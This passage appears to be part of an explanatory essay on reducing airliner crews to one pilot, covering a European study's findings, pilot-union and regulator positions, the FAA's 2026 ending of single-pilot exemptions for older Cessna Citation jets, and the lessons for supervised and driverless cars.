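A system that replaces the second pilot would have to detect almost at once that the remaining pilot was incapacitated, then choose an airport, fly there and land. Rutten and colleagues conclude that the aircraft must in practice be able to fly itself. Engineers would therefore have to solve most of the problem of removing both pilots before they could safely remove one. With the aircraft flying itself, the remaining pilot would mostly monitor it and occasionally have to make decisions at unpredictable moments,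 which is the job that Bainbridge thought people did badly.

The study does not show that an airliner with one pilot would be unsafe. Manufacturers gave the researchers few details of their planned systems, so nobody could test whether those systems would work. IFALPA, the pilots' federation, says that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot without compromising safety. That claim is stronger than the evidence, and the federation has an interest in protecting pilots' jobs. EASA plans to develop the new equipment in two-pilot cockpits first and reconsider once there is data.

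Small aircraft are already allowed to fly with one pilot, partly because fewer people would die in a crash, but American regulators have recently become stricter. On 28 September 2026 the FAA announced that it would end exemptions that let one pilot fly certain older Cessna Citation jets designed for two. National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026) reports that these jets, when flown by one pilot, had about twice the accident rate of Citations certified for one. Both groups flew with one pilot, so the comparison does not measure what a second pilot adds. The FAA also found missing training records and falsified checks. Of 14 organisations that held one type of exemption, 13 had lost it or failed to get it extended.

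A person supervising a partly automated car is like a single pilot with no required training and only seconds to respond. The European findings are therefore a reason to worry about supervised cars. They are less relevant to driverless cars, because EASA asked whether a new arrangement could match two airline pilots, whereas a driverless car has to improve on today's drivers.
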